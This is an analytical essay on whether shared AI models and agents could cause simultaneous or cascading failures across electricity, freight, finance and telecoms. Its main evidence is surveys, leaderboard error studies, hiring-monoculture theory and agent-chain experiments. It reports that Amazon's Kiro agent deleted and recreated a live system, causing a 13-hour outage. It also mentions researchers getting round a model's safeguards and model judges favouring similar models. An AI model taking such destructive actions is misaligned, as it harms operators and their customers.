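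Microsoft's Foundry offers models from several developers, so MISO and a freight company could both use it without sharing a model. Companies on different clouds can also use the same model, because Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A fault in Claude could therefore appear on all three, while a failure of one cloud would stop only the systems running there.

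### What security chiefs reported

The Internet Security Alliance (ISA), an American industry group, asked senior security staff in defence, energy, finance, health care and IT what problems AI was causing them. Its president, Larry Clinton, writes that each participant is responsible for defending an organisation that already runs AI at production scale.

Participants from all five sectors reported that they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. Clinton describes one sector that could not keep up even though it had a mature, well-funded AI programme with review boards and a single platform for deploying AI. The participants also thought that agents needed different governance from older AI, because agents use credentials and tools to act on other systems. They thought most of the risk came from those permissions and connections, and less from the model itself.

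The sectors differed in how much they let AI do. Lovejoy reported that agents were spreading fast but were typically semi-autonomous, and that Kyndryl had not really seen a fully autonomous one in production. Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026), based on a presentation by a vice-president of the equipment maker GE Vernova, says that AI already informs grid management and the dispatch of field crews. The controls it lists for factories and OT include logical separation from industrial control systems and mandatory human involvement in production decisions. The Mastercard executive said that human review of every important action may be too slow against attacks at machine speed, but that handing over authority without enough evidence is also risky.

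A survey by the security company Splunk also suggests that full deployment was still rare in early 2026. *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags* (Salivio, 2026) reports that only 6 per cent of 650 chief information security officers had fully deployed agents in security operations. The respondents included people from finance and telecoms, but the question was about security teams, so the result is weak evidence about agents that book freight or adjust a network.

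Clinton's strongest claim for premise 3 is that the same models, providers and deployment patterns appear in all five sectors, but he names none of them. In a later post in the same series, he writes that no mechanism exists to observe how heavily sectors depend on the same small set of models and clouds. If so, nobody has measured the overlap, and his earlier claim is an informed impression.

The agreement between the sectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the participants answered the same four questions and ISA then used AI tools to find what their reports had in common. Clinton describes the participants as chief information security officers, but the presenters from Mastercard, GE Vernova and Kyndryl did not hold that post. The defence presenter, from Leidos, did hold it and also chaired ISA's board, according to *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base*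 (Internet Security Alliance, 2026). ISA campaigns for incentives instead of uniform rules, and one of its eight shared findings is that all five sectors prefer incentives. Freight and telephone networks were not among the five, so the study covers only two of the sectors in the table.

Still, these people see contracts and systems that outsiders don't, so their reports are good evidence that agents are in use and spreading, though much weaker evidence about which models the agents use.

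### Why nobody can count the overlap

An operator may not know which AI models it uses. AI increasingly comes inside products that a company bought for some other purpose, so the company may never have decided to deploy it. GE Vernova's tens of thousands of suppliers are adopting AI too, and its customers have begun to ask how its own use of AI could affect them. An AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components in a product, would help, but Thapa and colleagues describe the tools for making one as immature.

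Even a complete list of which companies use which models might not be very informative. Suppose an electricity company and a bank each buy 20 software products, and each product has a 10 per cent chance of containing a particular model. If the products are independent, the chance that a company has the model somewhere is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, and the chance that both have it is about 77 per cent. Most such pairs of companies would then share the model, but often only in something like a tool for summarising meetings. Judging the danger would require knowing which products contain the model and what those products can change.

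Staff also use AI without approval, which security specialists call shadow AI. Thapa and colleagues give troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents as examples. An engineer might paste a fault report into a public chatbot and then change a setting on its advice. The log would show that the engineer made the change, and the chatbot would not appear in any contract or inventory. Someone at a bank could be using the same chatbot in the same way at the same time.

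Lovejoy wants operators of critical services to keep registers of their AI systems and agents, as Kyndryl does. Lovejoy (2026) lists a lack of governance for autonomous agents among the main gaps in current policy. Registers would cover many agents bought through normal purchasing, but somebody has to know an agent exists to list it. Agents commonly keep their credentials and connections after their work ends, so a forgotten one might still have write access.

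AI-written code is harder still to trace. GE Vernova's engineers use AI assistants to write software and firmware for products that can fail physically, and a bank's programmers may use the same assistants. The finished products may not contain a model, so a register of models would not show the connection. ARI cites a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of professional developers used AI tools daily, so the omission could be large.

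### How much of premise 3 is already true

The weak form of premise 3 requires only that the sectors use products built on the same model. This is already true for finance and communications. It is probably also true for electricity and logistics, because so few companies make the leading models, but the public evidence for those two sectors shows only shared clouds.

This overlap may not yet be very dangerous. A fault in Gemini that affected both Deutsche Telekom and Deutsche Bank might disrupt the mobile network, while at the bank it might lead analysts to produce a poor report. Much of the use so far has been in offices. In a 2025 MIT study that ARI cites, 40 per cent of surveyed companies had deployed general assistants such as ChatGPT or Copilot, but only 5 per cent had an enterprise-grade generative AI tool in production. Both figures have probably risen since.

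A single agent with an operator's access in two sectors is still a forecast. City platforms that combine several services are one place where it might happen first. But the danger from shared models could grow without any such agent. The Mastercard executive proposed starting with human review and giving machines more authority as evidence of their reliability builds up. If grid operators did the same, a tool like Genie could go from recommending maintenance decisions to making them, with no change of model or supplier.

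## Would AI systems in different sectors make the same mistake?

Premise 4 assumes that one flaw could cause failures in several sectors at once, even when nothing passes between them. Companies in finance and communications already use models from the same family, and some in electricity and freight run on the same cloud. But sharing a model would add little to the risk of several sectors failing together if the model went wrong at different times at each company.

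### Four ways for a shared model to fail

A model can become unavailable to everyone who uses it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone. General access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

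The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, not because of a technical fault. Customers lost access to the model, including those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an agent that could switch between models might have carried on. The suspension was probably an easy test of how operators cope with losing a model, because few would have relied on a three-day-old model for anything essential.

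An update can also change how a model behaves for all its users. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it rates as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flagged a request, the user would get a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. An engineering team that had tested its tools only with Fable 5 could therefore start getting some answers from a different model. This case is mild because Anthropic announced the change and reported no harm from it. CrowdStrike's faulty file did far more damage, but it did not involve a general-purpose model.

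A model's blind spot, a situation it handles badly, may go unnoticed until a rare event exposes it. For example, a model might plan well for a heatwave or a flood but badly for both at once. Lending offers a partial precedent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes two legal scholars who argued that lenders' increasingly similar ways of assessing credit "failed spectacularly" when the economy changed.

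Finally, the same input may mislead every copy. Suppose a weather service publishes temperatures in Fahrenheit but labels them Celsius. A person would notice a forecast of 80 degrees, but agents at a railway and a power company might both act on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs or scenarios, but it considers only agents within one organisation. The trick the Amazon researchers found was a deliberate input of this kind, and it would presumably have worked for other users too.

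A withdrawal affects every customer at once, and an update can too. A blind spot causes simultaneous failures only if the event that exposes it reaches several operators at about the same time, and the same is true of misleading input.

### Programs that failed together in 1986

Operators could buy different models to avoid sharing one, but this helps only if different models make different mistakes. Software engineers faced much the same question forty years ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses their majority answer. Engineers had assumed that the versions would fail independently.

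Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

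The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. By Knight and Leveson's statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Their tables show that using different versions still greatly reduced joint failures. The average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, and two identical copies of it would have failed together each of those times. Two different versions failed together about 13 times on average, or about 98 per cent less often. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about 0.4 times.

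About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. One explanation they considered was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

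The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming also attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. They had originally concluded only that using several versions would be less reliable than the theory predicted, and thought it might still be worth doing.

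The method used to be too expensive for most purposes. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes all the versions, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

### How alike are language models' errors?

There are reasons to expect different language models to make similar mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that few organisations can afford to build a leading model, that these models' training data overlap heavily, and that models may increasingly learn from text written by other models.

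*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

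Buying models from different companies would reduce this agreement only slightly. Pairs from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs on HuggingFace, and 2 points more often on Helm. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies made them. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so an operator that bought from both companies to be safe might have gained almost no protection. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

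These figures probably overstate how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so people taking the test would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Some answers marked correct may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Where all 37 chose the same answer, as they sometimes did, the answer key is worth checking.

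Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Two models that each get 10 per cent of questions wrong might both be wrong on 10 per cent of questions or on hardly any. In either case, they could give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. For infrastructure, how often models are wrong together usually matters more than whether their wrong answers match.

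Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and just as accurate:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 4 per cent. They would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 4 per cent, so we would expect them to agree on about 65 per cent of all questions. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is about 0.42. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so two models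 that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The pattern held within individual subjects, and harder questions did not seem to explain it.

They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a more accurate model from another family 67 per cent correct. If an operator uses one model to check a similar one, the checker may miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

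*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same tendency on new material. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often missed the right answer. If 15 models made their errors independently and each was right only 75 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The test covers one country's law and, like the other tests, uses questions with fixed answers.

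The evidence that different models make similar errors on such tests is therefore fairly strong. None of these tests asked models to run anything.

### A result about hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper contains probably the best-known mathematical result on algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. They prove that using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, even when both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

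An invented example shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Assume that the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

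| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, but once both use it, both are slightly worse off than before. If the shared ranking underrates a good candidate, both firms may pass that person over, whereas a second independent ranking might have corrected the mistake. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, a firm that chooses after its competitor must do better when that competitor is less accurate.

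This result has little to do with blackouts. The harm is a small fall in the average quality of decisions, and it occurs without a shock. It also depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, and a bank and an electricity company rarely compete for anything. The model could apply after a storm, when an electricity company and a telephone company might both want the same repair contractors. It would then predict that they choose contractors slightly less well, but it doesn't cover the failure of both networks.

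Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden conclude that it is less of a problem than critics have supposed. They reject the common claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people without a job, because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm the firms use. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

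This reassurance does not apply to infrastructure either. The total number of outages across operators is not fixed, so a shared flaw can increase the number that happen together.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining several algorithms into one, which could perform at least as well as using them separately. They doubt this is practical, and the failed majority vote on Colombian law is a reason to share that doubt.

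### The claim about single points of failure

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the strongest official statement of this half of premise 4. It states that widespread reliance on a few models creates "single points of failure". A fault in a model can reach every application that uses it, and one vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. Even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. More than 100 experts guided the report, so policymakers are likely to take the claim seriously.

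Bengio and colleagues' sources for this are mostly about other subjects. They cite three works for the claim that faults reach every application. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a theorem about hiring, Creel and Hellman discuss people whom a widely used algorithm shuts out of many opportunities, and Bommasani and colleagues ask whether systems with shared components reject the same people. For the claim about harm across several sectors, Bengio and colleagues cite a taxonomy of possible risks.

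As evidence that separately developed models are similar, Bengio and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues, who found that models' internal representations converge as the models improve. That convergence might lead to similar mistakes, but the finding doesn't establish that it does. The comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues are better evidence for this part of the claim because they measured the mistakes.

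Earlier editions were more tentative than the 2026 one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that flaws in dominant models "could cause simultaneous failures". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. The sources cited for the stronger 2026 wording do not seem to include a case in which a model's error stopped services in several sectors.

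If a company withdraws a model, everyone who uses it loses it, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. It is less obvious that a flaw in a model's judgement would cause simultaneous failures, so that claim needs evidence.

### Why the same flaw may not cause the same failure

Models on a leaderboard all answer the same questions, but operators give their agents different instructions, tools and data, and their staff check different things. A flaw in how a model reads dates might make a bank's agent reject a valid payment but never matter at a freight company whose booking software supplies the dates.

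Knight and Leveson's experiment offers some support for this reply. The four versions that confused angles with their cosines each failed between 71 and 206 times because of that fault, but it made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times. The fault with three points on a line made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times. The rest of each program affected when the shared mistake caused a failure.

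On the other hand, whenever the second of those versions failed, the first did too. Different instructions may also help less than operators hope. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's outputs stayed similar even when its prompts changed. That research compared answers to the same task, such as writing a piece of code, so it doesn't show what happens when the tasks differ as well.

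Human checks would help most if each operator's staff worked independently. Suppose the same flaw makes two operators' agents each issue a dangerous command on the same morning, and each operator's staff independently stop nine in ten such commands. The chance that both commands get through is 1 in 100. If both operators instead use the same second model as a checker, and it also stops nine in ten but always either stops both commands or misses both, the chance is 1 in 10.

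How much local differences between operators protect against a shared failure depends on the kind of failure. Local data and careful prompts don't help when a model is unavailable, so an operator then needs a fallback, such as a second model or staff who can do the work. Local differences give more protection against a bad update, because it may disrupt one task but not another. They should help most against blind spots and misleading inputs, which cause problems only where an operator encounters the trigger and lets the agent act on it.

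### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could build realistic simulations of two operators, such as an electricity distributor and a haulier, and give each an agent with its own instructions, tools and data. They would run the agents through thousands of simulated days, including some with rare weather, faulty sensors or bad data from a source that both operators use. They would measure how often both agents made a serious error on the same day.

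The important comparison is between pairs of agents that use the same model and pairs that use different models, on the same days. It would be misleading to compare the results only with how often both agents would err if their errors were independent, because a severe storm makes errors more likely at both operators whatever models they use. The researchers should also run some pairs with identical instructions and data, to find out how much local differences in these help prevent shared errors, and some with human staff who must approve commands at a realistic pace.

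Such an experiment is feasible if errors are fairly common. If each of two agents failed on 1 per cent of days and a tenth of those failures had a shared cause, both would fail on about 11 days in 10,000, compared with one day if their failures were independent.

Testing whether agents fail independently would be much harder with very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If two agents each failed independently on one day in a million, they would fail together on one day in a trillion. Such a test could therefore reveal a large shared risk, but it could never prove that the risk was negligible.

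If agents on the same model failed together far more often than agents on different models, even with their own instructions and human checks, that would strongly support the common-mode half of premise 4. If both rates were similarly low, the reply about local differences would be largely right, at least for blind spots and misleading inputs. If both were similarly high, as the leaderboard results suggest they might be, buying different models would not be enough to protect operators. They would need checks that do not depend on a language model, such as a relay that trips at a fixed current.

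## How could an agent carry an error from one sector into another?

Premise 4 also covers failures that can happen without a shared model. One operator's agent makes a mistake that disrupts a second operator in another sector, whose own systems were working properly. This could happen in four ways. One agent may have access to both operators' systems. The second operator's agent may rely on the first agent's output. Agents at both may read a shared record that has become wrong. Or many agents may react to the same signal at once and overload something they all use.

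Faulty data feeds and human mistakes could already carry errors between organisations. Agents can spread failures that used to stay within one sector only if they open new routes, so each case depends on what the agent adds.

### One agent with access to two sectors

Suppose a contractor uses one agent to dispatch an electricity company's repair crews and to route a haulier's lorries. A notice lists a bridge closure for 4/5, meaning 4 May, but the agent reads this as 5 April and saves that date in its notes. On 5 April it sends the lorries on a long detour and keeps half the repair crews on the far side of the river. When a power line fails on the near side, the agent leaves those crews where they are because the bridge is marked as closed in its notes. Both companies' software accepts the agent's commands because each has the right format and comes from a valid login.

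A faulty data feed could also have given both companies the wrong date, but each would have interpreted it separately, and a dispatcher at either one might have known the bridge was open. A human dispatcher could have misread the notice too, but few people have an operator's access in two sectors, and a person works more slowly. The agent could turn one misreading into hundreds of commands in both sectors before anyone looked at the notice.

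The simplest protection is to give each agent write access in only one sector and keep its notes separate. Asking the agent to check its own work would help less, because it would probably misread the date again. Checking live traffic data would show that the bridge was open.

None of the deployments described earlier gives an agent this much access, so the nearest evidence comes from inside one company. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described another recent outage involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. In both cases, the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

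Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It attributes the December outage to misconfigured access controls, which gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected a single service that shows customers what they spend, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon says the other outage did not affect a customer-facing service. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

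The two outages described by Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* show that an agent with an engineer's permissions can stop a live service. They can't show that agents cause more outages than people do, because Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and with that much use some outages will involve an AI tool by chance. Amazon's explanation was that permissions had been wrongly set, and the same mistake might also give an agent access to a second sector. In 2026, some agents under test reached the systems of outside organisations.

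### One agent's output as another's input

An agent could carry an error into another sector by passing on a guess without marking it as one. For example, a port's agent might use six-hour-old data to guess that a ship will dock at 06:00. A haulier's agent receives the time, with no sign that it is a guess, and books 40 lorries for 07:00. A bank's agent then treats the bookings as evidence that the goods have arrived and pays the seller. The ship docks at 16:00, nine hours after the lorries were due and after the seller has been paid.

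Ordinary software can cause similar trouble even when each program follows its rules. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a 2025 failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many others. A change in permissions made a database return duplicate results. Another program turned these into a valid but oversized file, which the software handling the traffic rejected.

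An agent can introduce an error that looks normal. A conventional feed from the port would probably have sent an old time or none, and the haulier's software could reject either with a simple rule. It is much harder to write a rule that rejects a plausible guess. A clerk at the port might have guessed too, but the haulier could have phoned to ask how sure the clerk was.

One remedy is to send the estimate with its uncertainty and the age of its data. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) recommend checkpoints where planning software accepts a model's output only if it passes tests, such as a limit on uncertainty. A person can review any output that fails. They give no data on how many errors this would catch. A model can also be confidently wrong, so the bank would do better to ask the port whether the ship had docked.

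*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors grow as text passes from one language model to the next. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten subjects such as DNA and black holes. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning less factual support.

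Errors mostly shrank in the three-agent chains, where the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. The later agent corrected or weakened 55 per cent of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, left 21 per cent unsupported and made 7 per cent worse.

But part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the best score, always went third. In other three-agent chains that ended with GPT-5.3, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when that model went first. Passing the text along therefore probably helped, but only about half as much as the main result suggests.

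Factual accuracy also fell from 0.79 to 0.77, partly because later agents deleted correct claims or made them wrong. An order that disappears from a freight company's schedule could do as much harm as a wrong one. Agents in different companies would also have less information than those in the experiment. The haulier's agent saw only an arrival time and had no access to the port's data.

### A shared record that has become wrong

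Many agents keep a memory of notes and past decisions that they search before acting, and several agents can share the same memory. Suppose one agent records that a substation will be out of service until Friday. Engineers finish the work on Tuesday, but nobody updates the record. On Wednesday, a telephone company's agent reads the record and delays switching on new equipment, and a haulier's agent reads it and sends frozen food to a more distant warehouse.

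People also rely on spreadsheets and databases that may be out of date, but a conventional database usually has a limited set of fields and somebody responsible for each. Agents may write their own conclusions into a shared memory, where other agents read them as facts. If the telephone company's agent adds a note that it has delayed work "because of the substation outage", a third agent will find two entries that appear to confirm each other.

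Xing and Lin recommend shared memory because it lets agents work from the same knowledge and act more consistently. This is an advantage when the knowledge is correct, but an error in it leads the agents to make the same mistake.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a factual error is in the input that all agents share or is given to only one agent. They tested three Qwen language models and six ways of organising a group of agents, using questions that require facts from several documents.

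An error in the shared input reduced the groups' accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. Groups using the strongest model still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the weaker models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh of agents, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a group that worked through rounds of feedback.

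These groups only answered questions and did not control any systems, and they were often wrong even without a planted error. Still, the large difference is a good reason for each operator to keep its own source for important facts. For example, the telephone company could ask the electricity company directly whether the substation was working. Shared records should also have expiry dates and show which agent wrote them and on what evidence. An operator that finds a false entry needs a list of everyone who has read it.

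It can be difficult to find where an error started. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly errors in each agent's input changed its output, and used this to build a table, W, of how much each agent's error adds to the others'. They then calculated the total effect from the sum

1 + W + W² + …

This resembles the earlier sum for R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, but here the sum always ends because the agents take a fixed number of turns. The method ranked conditions by how far errors spread, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers disabled one agent, a version of the method identified it in 77 per cent of trials, compared with 43 per cent for a simpler method that compared changes at each agent.

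Such a method would require companies in different sectors to share records of what their agents read and wrote. The companies may have commercial or legal reasons to refuse.

### Many agents reacting to one signal

Agents can also cause a failure when none of them has made an obvious mistake. Joe Vaccaro, the Cisco vice-president who wrote the SiliconANGLE article, imagines a database that slows down at 2:17 a.m. One agent doubles the database's capacity. Another, which controls costs, detects apparent waste and starts to merge databases. A third sends more traffic through them. Two minutes later the database layer is down, and engineers need three days to work out why.

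The story is invented, all three agents work on one company's computers, and Cisco sells monitoring tools of the kind Vaccaro thinks companies need. But something similar could happen between sectors. After a flood warning, agents at a hospital, a supermarket chain and a telephone company might all try to hire the same few generators. If the supermarket's or telephone company's agent acts first, it could take more than its company needs and leave the hospital without one.

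People have always rushed to buy scarce things, and Vaccaro compares this kind of failure to flash crashes in financial markets, which predate language-model agents. But unlike an older trading program, which reacts to prices, a general-purpose agent can respond to almost any message, such as a news report or a weather warning, and act on it in whatever sector it works. Agents in unrelated businesses could therefore respond to the same message within seconds.

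Random delays would help in some cases. If 1,000 agents send a request in the same second, they may overload the system that receives it. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, they will send fewer than two requests a second on average. Delays wouldn't increase the supply of generators, though, so somebody would still need to ration them.

### A false power shortage

In an invented example, an electricity operator expects demand of 5,000 MW between 18:00 and 20:00 and has 5,400 MW available. That figure already excludes a 600 MW power station closed for maintenance. The operator's forecasting agent subtracts the station again, gets 4,800 MW and publishes a warning of a 200 MW shortage. Agents at three other companies read the warning and act on it.

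| Time | System | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Electricity forecast | Warns of a 200 MW shortage from 18:00 to 20:00 | Three other agents receive a false warning |
| 14:05 | Freight scheduler | Closes the depot from 18:00 to 20:00 and moves that period's 60 lorries to 16:00–18:00, when 80 are already due | The depot can load only 100 lorries in that time, so 40 must wait until after 20:00 |
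| 14:10 | Payment system | Cuts the haulier's fuel credit for the rest of the day from £30,000 to £10,000, in case a power cut prevents card checks | At £200 a lorry, 50 of the 100 loaded lorries cannot refuel |
| 17:30 | Mobile network | Enters energy-saving mode, which cuts capacity by 30 per cent | Evening traffic needs 80 per cent of normal capacity, so an eighth of it has no room |

The power stays on all evening, but 90 of the 140 lorries are late. Their drivers may also have trouble phoning the depot or the card company. The freight and payment agents' errors make each other worse, because the haulier needs extra fuel that afternoon but has less credit to buy it.

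The same false warning might have done less damage if people had made these decisions. The predicted shortage was only 4 per cent of demand, which a grid operator can often cover with imports or by paying factories to use less power. An experienced manager might have known this and waited for an update.

Suppose an engineer finds the mistake at 15:30 and publishes a correction. The freight scheduler could still restore the original times, since the busy loading period doesn't start until 16:00. The mobile network would keep its full capacity if its agent checked the warning again at 17:30. However, the haulier's credit might stay low if the payment company allows its agent to cut limits but requires a person to raise them. The correction works only if each system records which warning caused its action and can reverse that action.

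The error could also return to the electricity sector. Suppose hauliers in the region have 5,000 electric lorries that normally charge overnight. After the warning, their agents all decide to charge between 17:00 and 18:00. At 100 kW each, the lorries would need 500 MW. If the grid had only 400 MW to spare in that hour, the false warning would have caused a real shortage of 100 MW. Past cascades seldom began in transport and ended in a power cut, so this would be more clearly a new kind of failure than the delayed deliveries.

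### Would checks between organisations stop most errors?

An agent's error may not spread far, because companies don't believe everything other companies send them. A bank checks a payment instruction before acting on it. Grid operators study requests from their neighbours and sometimes refuse them, as MISO's neighbours did in 2021. Each boundary between organisations gives somebody a chance to notice an error, and most errors might get no further than the first boundary.

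The experiments partly support this. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, later agents removed more unsupported material than they added. Yu and colleagues found that groups coped fairly well when only one agent received an error. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found that checking helped. They compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with equal computing budgets. The tasks included web browsing, financial analysis and programming.

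Errors in the agents' working steps grew by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central coordinator checked the work. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so the higher figure reflects the lack of checking and doesn't measure how errors pass between agents. The lower figure is only partly reassuring, since errors still grew with a coordinator.

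A check can also fail because the checker agrees too readily. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors instead of assessing them independently. A payment company's agent might accept the false power warning more readily after seeing that the haulier had already changed its schedule. The schedule change would look like confirmation, even though the haulier had no information beyond the warning.

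None of these experiments used separate organisations with their own data, staff and reasons for caution. In their review of AI and infrastructure security, Thapa and colleagues found little research on cascades between systems. Only 23 of the 226 sources they kept dealt with it, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They attribute this "comparatively sparse" evidence to the difficulty of observing and validating cascades. These counts measure what researchers have written about, so they don't show that such failures are rare. The review also included accidents only if they had some connection with security, so it may have missed relevant work on ordinary errors.

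Thapa and colleagues argue that AI could leave less time for checks, because physical failures spread over hours while automated decisions take effect almost at once. This overstates the difference, since the Spanish grid collapsed within seconds in 2025 and AI was not involved. The argument is more convincing for freight and payments, where a person might once have taken an hour to read a warning and decide what to do.

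How well checks work also depends on how the error travels. Suppose each organisation independently stops nine in ten false messages. An error that passes through three organisations in turn will get past all three once in 1,000 times. But if one organisation sends the same error to 100 others, ten will act on it on average. Yu and colleagues similarly found that an error in the shared input did far more damage than an error at one agent.

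The objection is therefore fairly convincing for errors that move along a chain of organisations, but much less so for errors in forecasts, prices and records that many agents read at once. The best time to check those is before publication. If someone at the electricity operator had compared the forecast with the maintenance schedule at 14:00, the other three companies would have had no error to catch.

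## Does connecting networks make large failures more likely?

When one company's agent starts acting on another's data, their systems become more closely connected. A well-known mathematical result from 2010 suggests that such connections can turn a modest failure into a total collapse, but later researchers found that connections can also stop failures. The results differ mainly because the researchers assumed different things about what passes between the networks and what happens when a connection breaks.

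### Two networks that need each other

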